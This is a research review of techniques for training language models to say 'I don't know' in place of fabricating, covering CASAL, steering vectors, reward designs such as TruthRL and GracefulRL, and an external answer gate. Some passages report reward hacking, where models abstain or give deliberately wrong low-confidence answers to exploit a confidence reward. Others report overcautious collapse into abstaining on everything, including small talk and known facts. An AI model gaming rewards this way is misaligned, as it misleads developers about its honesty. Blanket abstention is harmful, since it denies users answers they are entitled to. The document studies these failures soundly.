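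Whether CASAL is worth using depends on how many of the questions the model can already answer. Excluding borderline questions, Llama can correctly answer about 73% of the web questions in TriviaQA and 26% of those in PopQA. If the test questions have the same mix, CASAL prevents about 5 fabrications per hundred questions on TriviaQA and loses about 4 right answers, while on PopQA it prevents about 37 and loses 2. The method is clearly worthwhile for obscure facts, but on TriviaQA it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does real harm.

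These figures are rough because a program identifies abstentions by searching for set phrases. When asked for the mother of Prince Louis, Duke of Nemours, the trained model began one reply with "I do not have information" and then mentioned a Duke of Nemours who lived from 1868 to 1926. The real duke was born in 1814. The program counts this reply as an abstention, despite the invented dates, because it contains a listed phrase. The program may also miss real abstentions, since the published list lacks "unable to verify", which appears in many of the sample replies.

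The phrase search also makes the results on known questions harder to interpret. It counted the original model as abstaining on 18% of the known PopQA questions, but the model was also scored as correct on 91%. These add up to 109%, so some replies must have counted as both abstentions and correct answers. By the phrase search, CASAL raised abstention on known questions from 8% to 12% on TriviaQA and from 18% to 19% on PopQA.

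General ability hardly changed. The MMLU score stayed at 68.0%, while scores fell from 77.5% to 77.0% on school mathematics and from 33.3% to 33.2% on hard science questions. The score on MT-Bench, which rates multi-turn conversations on a scale up to ten, rose from 7.4 to 7.6.

### Data and compute

CASAL's main advantage is that it needs little data and compute. With 640 training examples, it matched or beat the other methods trained on 12,800. Yang and colleagues report in an earlier version of the paper that a training run took two to five minutes on a single graphics processor.

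They also calculate that training with CASAL takes about a thirtieth of the compute per token of LoRA, a common efficient method that freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices. If one pass of a token through the whole model takes 1 unit of compute, working out how to change all the weights takes about 2 more, so full fine-tuning takes 3. LoRA trains few weights but still runs the whole model, so it takes slightly more than 1. CASAL runs only one matrix, with about 1% of the model's parameters, and takes 0.03.

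This calculation leaves out the compute used for labelling. Sampling ten answers to a question takes at least 10 units, while three rounds of CASAL training on the question's last token take about 0.09. The comparison is still fair because the other methods need the same labels, but nearly all of CASAL's compute goes into finding out what the model knows. Needing only 640 labelled questions may therefore save as much compute as the more efficient training does.

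The comparison with steering at run time is less convincing. Contrastive Activation Addition reduced fabrication about as well as CASAL, but accuracy on known questions fell from about 90% to 10%. The 10% figure comes from steering at layer 30, whereas CASAL's accuracy of over 80% comes from layers 10 to 20. Yang and colleagues chose layer 16 for CASAL partly because run-time steering preserved known answers there, so the gap at that layer is probably much smaller.

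### Unfamiliar data and other architectures

CASAL outperformed the other methods most clearly when models trained on TriviaQA were tested on EntityQA, the questions about players, films, cities and songs that Ferrando and colleagues had used. The CASAL model answered 11.7% of the unknown questions, compared with 12.8% after GRPO, 18.3% after DPO and 23.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. It got 95.8% of the known questions right, while the others got 81 to 87%.

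However, the size of the improvement over the original model is uncertain. The paper gives the original model's fabrication rate on EntityQA as 50.74% and its accuracy as 95.82%. Both figures are identical to those for TriviaQA's web questions, and another table lists the original model's accuracy on EntityQA as 88.59%. The 50.74% and 95.82% figures are probably a copying error.

CASAL also worked on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers questions about images. Fabrication fell from 72% to 33% on unknown dishes and from 76% to 31% on unknown landmarks. Abstention rose from 14% to 25% on known dishes but stayed at about 3% on known landmarks.

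The third model, OLMoE, is a mixture of experts. Each of its layers contains 64 small networks, called experts, and eight of them process each token. Known and unknown questions mostly activated the same experts, so there was no separate expert for unknown questions to adjust. Yang and colleagues trained matrices across the experts and left the component that chooses between them unchanged. Fabrication fell by 43 points with no loss of accuracy on known questions.

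All these tests involve short answers. CASAL has no published results on long answers or on models that reason at length before they answer.

### Invented names

Questions about things that don't exist give the clearest contrast between what a model knows and what it doesn't. *Where Confabulation Lives* (Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, 2025) paired questions about real and invented entities in eight categories, including proteins, airports, celebrities and medical conditions. Asked about the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", Llama 3 8B listed headaches and numbness. When the researchers steered the model at layer 14, it replied that there was no such disorder.

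To make the vector, they reduced the recorded states to a few components that each use only some of the state's entries. They averaged each of the two groups in that smaller space and converted the difference between the averages back into a full vector. When applied strongly, this sparse vector produced less incoherent text than the plain difference of averages for a similar effect.

A vector made only from celebrity questions reduced fabrication in the other categories too. At moderate strengths it left answers about real entities mostly intact, but at extreme strengths the model began to abstain on questions about real entities as well. A classifier trained on the celebrity questions distinguished real from invented entities in the other categories with 91.5 to 99% accuracy, while one trained on the medical questions was close to chance in most of them.

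The contrast is also easier than the one a deployed model has to draw. Leonardo da Vinci and an invented pianist are at opposite extremes of familiarity, and most of the difficult questions are about subjects in between. "There is no such disorder" is a good reply when the disorder is invented, but it would be a fabrication if the question were about a rare but real disease.

### Abstaining on small talk

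Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, found this problem with a question about real people. They asked who famously had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. The answer is Cleopatra, but both models they steered toward abstention gave false denials. Llama 3.1 said there was no record of any such person, and Gemma 3 called it a trick question and said neither man had children.

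Lim and colleagues built their vector from three kinds of unanswerable question: questions whose answer is missing from a supplied text, math problems with no solution, and questions with a false premise. They computed a difference of averages for each kind, then extracted the main direction the three differences shared. They tested the vector on new prompts with Llama, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma. The table gives the range of abstention rates across the three models, with 50 prompts of each type.

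| Prompts | No steering | Steering toward abstention | Random vector of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective questions | 20–24% | 92–98% | 18–34% |
| Ambiguous questions | 0–14% | 88–92% | 12–16% |
| Recent or fast-changing facts | 2–44% | 94–96% | 8–48% |
| Casual conversation | 8–14% | 64–90% | 4–10% |

Abstention was appropriate for the first three types, and steering seems to work very well there. But it had nearly the same effect on conversation. Llama normally answered "Hey man, what's up?" with "Not much, just here to help", but with steering it replied that there was no prior conversation or context. Qwen's figure of 64% is low partly because 13 of its 50 replies were garbled, and 86% of the readable ones were abstentions.

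The models also abstained on 88 to 93% of TriviaQA questions they had previously answered. Lim and colleagues suggest that the vector may represent a broader tendency to withhold a response. However, they chose the vector's strength based on how well it made models abstain on answerable questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a weaker vector would be more selective.

They also found that weakening a model's tendency to abstain can weaken its safety refusals, so a developer who changes one should test the other.

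### When the shift detects ignorance

A fixed steering vector contains no information about the question. It can be selective only if later layers respond differently to different questions, or if the steering strength happens to be enough to cause abstention on questions the model can't answer but not on those it can. Kumaran and colleagues saw little selectivity when they steered Gemma's confidence. Hasanov and colleagues vary the strength according to the evidence for abstention, so their method combines the vector with a detector.

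CASAL's training objective builds a detector into the layer. Suppose the layer can't distinguish between the questions in some group, and a share p of them are unknown, counting known and unknown questions equally overall. Squared error is lowest when the layer aims for the average of their targets, so the best shift is

p × αv − (1 − p) × αv = (2p − 1) × αv

At p = 0.9, the layer moves the state 80% of the full distance toward abstention. At p = 0.1, it moves the state equally far toward answering, and at p = 0.5 it leaves the state unchanged. One small part of a layer can only approximate this rule, but the rule explains how CASAL can reduce fabrication without suppressing most known answers. It also implies that CASAL will push the model toward answering an unknown question if that question produces the same internal state as the known ones.

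The detector must be using more than the type of question, although type does help predict what Llama knows. In PopQA, Llama knows 508 of the 620 clearly labelled capitals but only 33 of 575 birthplaces. A rule that answered only the types of question Llama usually gets right would catch 95% of the unknown questions, but it would answer only 35% of the known ones. CASAL gets 84% of the known questions right.

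A model trained with CASAL could still be relying on whether a name is familiar. PopQA and EntityQA contain many obscure people and works, so a model that used only name recognition would do well on both. A better test would use questions about obscure facts about famous people.

CASAL trains on factual questions, so its loss does not determine how the trained model responds to a greeting. The steady MT-Bench score suggests that the model can still hold a conversation, but Yang and colleagues did not count how often it abstains in small talk, where the vector used by Lim and colleagues failed.

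## Reinforcement learning that rewards admitting ignorance

R-Tuning and CASAL need labels that record what a model knows before training starts. Reinforcement learning tests the model during training instead. The model writes several answers to each question, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. In GRPO, the algorithm most of these studies use, the push on an answer is its advantage:

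advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model writes a group of eight answers, of which one is a lucky guess, three are wrong and four are "I don't know". The average reward is 0.125, so the lucky guess has a normalized advantage of +2.65 and the other seven have −0.38 each. Whenever a guess is lucky, training therefore discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a wrong answer. If the group contains no right answer, every advantage is zero and nothing changes, so this reward never makes abstention more likely.

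### The hallucination tax

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested four Qwen and Llama models before and after reinforcement finetuning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The prompts told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply to 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other models also started low and ended near zero.

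To restore abstention, the researchers replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones. OpenAI's o3-mini made these by altering ordinary problems, such as by deleting a necessary number, making a condition vague or removing the question itself. One original problem is about 1,000-element subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015, while the altered version specifies only "some positive integers". Two of the researchers checked 300 alterations and judged 87% of them correct. The reward was 1 for a right answer to an answerable problem or "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise.

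The table compares ordinary training with the 10% mixture. The last column averages five tests of answerable mathematics.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable word problems | Abstained on unanswerable factual questions | Abstained on altered competition problems | Right on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
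| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

Average accuracy fell by a modest 2 to 4 points, though accuracy on one contest, the AMC, fell by 3 to 10. The smallest model began to abstain reliably only when 30% of the problems were unanswerable. When 50% were unanswerable, average accuracy fell by about 10 points for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama.

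The reward explains why larger shares of altered problems do more harm. Abstaining earns more than answering whenever a problem is more likely to be unanswerable than to be answered correctly. If a model can't tell altered problems from intact ones, a 10% share makes abstaining worthwhile on problems it would solve less than 11% of the time. At 50%, abstaining is always at least as good as answering.

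This reward doesn't teach a model to admit that a solvable problem is too hard for it, because "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer on such a problem. As with [refuse], the labels depend on the question and not on the model. The factual test also contained no answerable questions, so the 94% and 99% figures could partly reflect a tendency to abstain on anything outside mathematics.

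### A separate reward for abstaining

A reward with three levels removes the need for such labels. A right answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r. If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Answering is better than abstaining when 2p − 1 > r, which means

p > (1 + r) / 2

With r = 0 the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with r = 0.5 when it is more than 75% likely.

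This is the penalty rule for tests on a different scale. Subtracting r from all three rewards and dividing by 1 − r gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −(1 + r)/(1 − r) for a wrong answer, so r = 0.5 is equivalent to a penalty of 3. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses the penalty version for training and suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. With a penalty of 100, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above about 99%.

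In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried several values of r on two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. They used MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I Don't Know" as a fifth option. The prompt told the models to answer only if certain. Training used about 8,000 questions. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

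| Reward r | Answer if p exceeds | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Abstention rises with r, as the formula predicts. At r = 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 27% to 10% of questions, but its right answers also fell by 17 percentage points. This one-to-one tradeoff is still better than abstaining at random, which would lose about 2.4 right answers for every wrong one avoided.

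The other three Qwen runs are hard to call improvements. At r = 0, the trained model's average reward is 0.557 − 0.270 = 0.29 per question, while the untrained model's would have been 0.38. Training also lowered the average reward at r = −0.25 and r = −0.5. With only about 100 test questions, however, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of ten percentage points, so some of these differences may be noise.

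### Abstentions the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model produces. On MATH, a set of competition problems without answer options, untrained Granite abstained in 0.03% of its answers, so with eight answers per problem, an abstention would appear for about one problem in 400. Jha and colleagues therefore fine-tuned some copies of Granite on examples of abstention before the reinforcement learning. In one set of examples, they replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". In the other, they replaced the answers to questions Granite had got wrong, as in R-Tuning.

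| Granite 2B on MATH | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.0% | 54.0% | 0.03% |
| Reinforcement learning only, r = −0.25 | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
| Random abstentions first, r = −0.5 | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% |
| R-Tuning first, r = −0.5 | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% |

The first fine-tuning did make the model abstain. Jha and colleagues stress that the random version made half as many errors as the untrained model, while its accuracy was about ten points lower. But reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy by 20 points. Compared with that model, which never abstains, the random version makes 8 fewer errors per 100 problems but also gives 31 fewer right answers. It is right on only 57% of the problems it answers, compared with 66% for the model trained with reinforcement learning alone.

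Surprisingly, random labels did better here than labels based on what the model got wrong. The researchers attribute this to the share of abstentions in the R-Tuning data, about 60%, and suggest 20 to 30% instead. On the medical questions, by contrast, Granite abstained only 4 to 8% of the time after R-Tuning, whatever the reward, and answered more questions correctly than the version trained on random labels.

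### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Virginia and Meta, used the three-way reward with r = 0 on larger models and got much better results. The models were trained on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions with retrieved documents, and a language model judged their answers.

They explain this with a group of two answers, one an abstention and one a fabrication. If everything except a right answer earns −1, the two rewards are equal and training changes nothing. With three reward levels, the abstention earns 0 and the fabrication −1, so the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the fabrication −1. If the other answer is right instead, it earns 1 and the abstention gets an advantage of −1. Training therefore encourages abstention on questions where the model's attempts usually fail and discourages it where they usually succeed. Because the model keeps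 writing new answers, the questions on which it is encouraged to abstain change with its knowledge, which isn't possible with fixed labels.

The table shows Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG.

| Training | With documents: right | Wrong | Abstained | Without documents: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Reward of +1 or −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
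| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

When given documents, TruthRL produces more right answers than the untrained model and fewer than half as many wrong ones. Compared with the two-level reward, it avoids 20 errors per hundred questions and loses fewer than four right answers. Over CRAG and three other tests, the trade-off is a little worse, with 29 errors avoided and 8 right answers lost, but it is still far better than what Jha and colleagues found.

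The comparison with R-Tuning is less fair than it looks. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and labelled the question unknown only if all 256 were wrong. One correct answer was enough for a question to count as known, so their version of R-Tuning trained the model to answer many questions it would nearly always get wrong.

They also varied the abstention reward and concluded that zero is best. That conclusion depends on their score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and so already sets the penalty for a wrong answer at 1.

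| Reward r | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at penalty 1 | Score at penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

With a penalty of 3, r = 0.5 does best of the three values, and it is the one that matches that penalty. The formula also predicts which answers the model should stop giving. When r rises from 0 to 0.5, these are the answers with a 50% to 75% chance of being right. The share of questions the model answered fell by 9.7 points, and the share it answered correctly fell by 6.1 points. If the only change was that the model withheld some of its earlier answers, 63% of the withheld answers had been right, which is within the predicted range.

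### RLCR and stated confidence

RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), a method from MIT, keeps the model answering but makes it state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give this reward for an answer with stated confidence q:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a forecast was from the outcome. Take an answer with a 30% chance of being right.

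| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.3 × 0.99 − 0.7 × 0.81 = −0.27 |
| 30% | 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = +0.09 |

If p is the true chance of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, so accurate confidence maximizes the expected reward. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also does better by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

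The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs, after removing none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed for the answer. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% with the ordinary reward. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 0.37 to 0.03. The AUROC of the stated confidence rose from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.69.

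MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an article published before the work's presentation at a 2026 conference, reports that calibration error fell by up to 90%. On six tests the model hadn't trained on, it fell by about half, from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still a large error.

Reporting confidence also isn't the same as abstaining. A calibrated model's expected reward, p², is never negative, so the model always does at least as well by giving its best guess, however unlikely, as by abstaining. The user sees that guess unless a program hides answers whose confidence is below some cut-off. An AUROC of 0.69 limits how well any cut-off can separate correct answers from wrong ones.

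Applying an adjustable threshold to a model's stated confidence lets one trained model serve several cut-offs. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this method, and its models fabricate less as the threshold rises. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) puts the threshold in the prompt and trains the model to abstain accordingly, so no separate rule is needed. It also points out that a fixed three-way reward builds in a single attitude to risk.

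### Exploiting a confidence reward

A poorly chosen scoring rule can reward a model for being wrong on purpose. If the reward used the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score, a right answer with stated confidence q would earn 1 + ln q and a wrong one ln(1 − q). A model that had a 10% chance of being right and stated that confidence would earn 0.10 − 0.33 = −0.23 on average. A deliberately absurd answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn exactly 0. By this calculation, the absurd answer earns more than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below about 65%. The logarithmic score allows this because its penalties have no limit. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded score such as Brier's avoids the problem if the reward for a right answer is large enough.

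Models can also abstain to exploit a confidence reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma models with several such rewards and counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Abstention generally rose as accuracy fell, and the study concludes that the models mostly abstained to earn reward for being wrong at low confidence. Rewards that removed the benefit of doing this generally reduced abstention. A developer who saw only the transcripts might mistake such a model for an honest one.

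### Collapse into constant abstention

At r = 0.3, Granite fails in the opposite way, abstaining on every question. Always abstaining earns a reward of 0.30 per question, only slightly less than the 0.32 that the policy Granite learned at r = 0 would have earned.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, and the pull toward the original model, explain how this happens. If answering everything earns less on average than abstaining, training first pushes abstention up everywhere, because the same weights handle easy and hard questions. As answers become rare, so do the occasions to learn that some of them are worth giving. In their analysis, the push from the reward is proportional to

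P(answer) × P(abstain)

which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which ought to prevent such drift, but that pull contains the same factor and fades at the same rate.

The results of Jha and colleagues fit this account. Without the option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% of the medical questions right, so always answering would earn −0.06. This is less than the abstention reward at r = 0 and r = 0.3, the two settings where Granite abstained on most questions. Qwen, which never collapsed, got 67.5% right, so always answering would earn it 0.35, more than any of the four abstention rewards.

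Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from essentially 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the model kept answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly and recovered after more than 6,000 steps, though they ran that experiment only once.

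They also found that GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the size of the penalty irrelevant when answers are rare. Suppose a group has seven abstentions, each scored 0, and one answer. If the answer is right and earns +1, its advantage is +2.65. If it is wrong, its advantage is −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Training then encourages any answer with more than a 50% chance of being right, although a penalty of 9 should require more than 90%.

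TruthRL seems to have avoided this for two reasons. Its penalty is already 1, so the division changes nothing, and when given documents, untrained Llama received slightly more reward for answering than for abstaining. The results without documents are harder to explain, because untrained Qwen2.5-7B got 31% right and 48% wrong, yet it still answered a third of the questions after training.

Their remedy is to remove abstention from training. The model always answers and reports its confidence in a separate output. This is similar to RLCR but gives more weight to correctness. The program applies a confidence cut-off only when the model is in use. *UCPO* keeps abstention in training, but normalizes answers and abstentions separately and adjusts the abstention reward as the model changes.

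### Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, change the objective instead. They give 1 for success, 0 for an error and c for a safe fallback such as abstaining, so answering pays when p exceeds c. This is the three-way reward on a scale from 0 to 1. With ordinary training, a small network that had to solve a maze or retreat to a safe square ended up always retreating at every c from 0.3 up. Their method, GracefulRL, maximizes

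(1 − c) × ln P(right) + c × ln P(not wrong)

A logarithm is steep near zero, so the gradient toward right answers grows as they become rarer. For a model that abstains 98% of the time, answers correctly 1% of the time and incorrectly 1%, with c = 0.4, the ordinary gradient on the logit for a right answer is 0.01 × (1 − 0.402) = 0.006. With the new objective it is about 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.59, roughly a hundred times as large. The model must still sample a right answer occasionally, because otherwise training has none to reinforce.

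The new objective also changes the ideal behaviour slightly. If a model solves a problem with probability q whenever it tries, it maximises the objective by always trying when q ≥ c and by trying in a share (1 − c)/(1 − q) of cases otherwise. At c = 0.8 and q = 0.5, it should try 40% of the time, whereas under the plain reward it should always abstain.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with five values of c, each tied to a sentence in the prompt, from "always attempt an answer" to "be quite careful and avoid guessing". The prompt can therefore set how cautious a single model is. On AIME, a hard contest, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 79.1% of problems incorrectly with the least cautious prompt and 8.9% with the most cautious, while the share it solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points. It avoided about 23 errors for each correct answer lost, compared with about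 4 for random abstention. Across the range of settings, it also solved more problems with fewer errors than a model trained with RLCR and a cut-off.

If the bold version attempts every problem, it solves 21% of them and the cautious version solves 18%. About a third of the cautious version's answers would then be wrong, although with c = 0.8 it should answer only when it is at least 80% confident. In the game Minesweeper, where the model could fall back on surviving without finishing, training with c = 0.5 reduced errors from 17.0% to 6.0% and raised wins from 67.4% to 77.4%. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to stay safe led the model to positions from which it could win.

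### Transfer to other subjects

Abstention learned this way carries over to new subjects better than abstention learned through R-Tuning. After TruthRL training on CRAG's factual questions, Llama got 84.6% of school mathematics problems right and 12.7% wrong, compared with 83.0% and 16.3% before training. After R-Tuning, it abstained on 91% of them. On CRAG questions that almost none of the methods could answer, a model trained with TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time, while some models trained only for accuracy fabricated nearly every answer.

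GracefulRL trained only on mathematics, but its more cautious prompts also produced more appropriate abstentions on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions from many fields. The F1 score for abstention rose from 0.47 at c = 0.2 to 0.68 at c = 0.8.

Abstention learned on mathematics is less certain to transfer to unfamiliar facts. A model can detect that a calculation has gone wrong or that a problem lacks a number, and the GracefulRL model often wrote such remarks before abstaining. Recalling a birthday involves no intermediate steps to check. The hallucination-tax study and AbstentionBench mostly use questions that nobody could answer as asked, so TruthRL's results on ordinary factual questions are better evidence about abstention on unfamiliar facts.

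### The need for checkable answers

All these rewards depend on a program that grades answers accurately, and the three-way reward is especially sensitive to grading errors. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a simple rule-based check, the trained model gave 3.6% wrong answers and almost no right ones, and abstained on everything else. A strict rule rejects correct answers in unexpected wording, which makes answering look riskier than it is. If the rule accepts only two-thirds of right answers, a model trained with r = 0 needs a 75% chance of being right, rather than 50%, before answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

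Language-model judges can recognize paraphrased answers, but they also make mistakes. Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can grade, because a judge may give credit to vague, hedged text. Multiple-choice questions avoid the need to judge wording, but a model that guesses still earns the full reward a quarter of the time.

The experiments therefore mostly use short facts, multiple-choice exam answers and numerical results. For a medical explanation or a biography, a single reward for the whole answer can't separate the true statements from the invented ones, so a developer would need to check each claim, as HALT does.

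## The composite gate, an external check that blocks unsupported answers

Training a model to abstain requires access to its weights, but many developers who build on a commercial model can see only its text output. An external gate can work with that output alone. It examines each finished answer and either shows it or replaces it with a notice of abstention. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) combines such a gate with a written instruction to abstain.

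### How the gate scores an answer

The gate computes three numbers between 0 and 1:

- Self-consistency (A): the model answers the question three times with random sampling, and A is the share of answers that agree with the majority.
- Stability under paraphrase (P): the model answers a reworded question, and P is the overlap in wording between the two answers.
- Citation coverage (C): the share of the answer's content words that also occur in the supplied text, or 0 if there is no text.

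It combines them into a support deficit:

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

The gate blocks the answer if S is above 0.55, which means that the three numbers average less than 0.45.

Suppose a user supplies a short biography of the invented composer Anna Keller and asks where she died. The text gives her birthplace, Graz, but nothing about her death. The model answers "Vienna" twice and "Salzburg" once, then "Linz" when the question is reworded. The first row of the table shows the result, and the other two rows cover questions about her birthplace.

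| Question | A | P | C | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of death, missing from the text | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 | Blocked |
| Birthplace, given in the text | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Shown |
| Birthplace, where a second text has Vienna instead of Graz | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Shown |

In the last row, the sources contradict each other, but the model answers "Graz" every time. The gate can't detect the problem because the answer is stable and its only content word appears in one of the sources.

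### Fifty questions, forty of them unanswerable

Hintsanen wrote ten questions for each of five situations. In the first, the text contains the answer. In the other four, the text is empty or lacks the answer, two sources conflict, the text covers the right topic without answering the question, or the prompt demands a confident answer to an unanswerable question. The system should therefore answer ten questions and abstain on forty.

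All three models are from OpenAI and are now old. Each cell gives the share of questions handled correctly, counting proper abstentions, followed by the share of all questions that got a fabricated answer. The last row is a calculation for comparison.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 62% / 38% | 70% / 30% | 50% / 50% |
| Instruction only | 98% / 0% | 98% / 0% | 94% / 6% |
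| Gate only | 80% / 20% | 82% / 18% | 76% / 24% |
| Instruction and gate | 98% / 0% | 98% / 0% | 96% / 4% |
| Abstaining on everything | 80% / 0% | 80% / 0% | 80% / 0% |

Hintsanen concludes that nearly eliminating fabrication required both the instruction and the gate. The table doesn't support this for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, where the instruction alone brought fabrication to zero. Adding the gate improved the result on one question out of 150, for GPT-3.5-turbo.

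The one advantage of the gate alone was that it never blocked an answerable question. The instruction made GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o abstain on 10% of the answerable questions, and the combined system did the same because it abstains whenever either part does. But there were only ten answerable questions, so 10% is a single question for each model.

Conflicting sources caused most of the gate's errors. With both GPT-4o models, it let through seven of the ten answers to questions with such sources. Among the answers it missed, A was at least 0.67, P at least 0.46 and C at least 0.26. An answer with all three at their minimum would have a deficit of 0.54, just below the cut-off. A stricter cut-off would catch that answer but not one like Keller's birthplace, which had a deficit of zero. Hintsanen suggests adding a separate check for contradictions between sources.

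### One hundred questions without any text

The second test used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and supplied no text with them. Hintsanen counted every answer as a hallucination, even if it was true, because the model had been given no evidence. Without a safeguard, all three models answered every question. The instruction made both GPT-4o models abstain on all 100 questions, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62. The gate alone blocked 98 to 100 of each model's answers.

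Hintsanen takes this as evidence that the gate guarantees a minimum level of abstention however capable the model is. But a gate that blocked everything would score 100% on this test, since abstaining is always the expected response.

The formula also makes blocking likely here, because C is zero without a text, so A and P must add up to at least 1.35 for an answer to pass. If the program counts the three samples as three different answers, A is 1/3, and the gate blocks the answer even when P is 1, since 1 − (1/3 + 1)/3 = 0.556. A better test would include questions the model can answer from memory, to show how many right answers the gate withholds.

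The combined system abstained on 98 questions with GPT-4o-mini, two fewer than with the instruction alone. This shouldn't be possible for a system that abstains whenever either part does, so the two runs probably differed by chance. The gate's gain for GPT-3.5-turbo in the first test was also only two points.

Hintsanen estimates that the method needs 22 model calls per question, but the steps listed in the paper (three samples, two paraphrase probes, one gated answer and one instructed answer) add up to only seven. Seven calls per question is still a lot for an improvement on one question in 150.

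### Instructions without a gate

An instruction adds only a few tokens to the prompt. The most developed version is the I-CALM prompt by Zong and colleagues, which asks the model for its confidence and gives it payoffs and principles. The payoffs are 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 70%. A well-calibrated model that followed this rule would get fewer than 30% of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini got 36% wrong on PopQA, so it did not apply the rule accurately.

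Removing one part of the prompt at a time shows what each contributes:

| Prompt for GPT-5-mini | Questions answered | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 56% | 36% |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% |
| Without principles | 68% | 42% |
| Without the confidence request | 25% | 26% |

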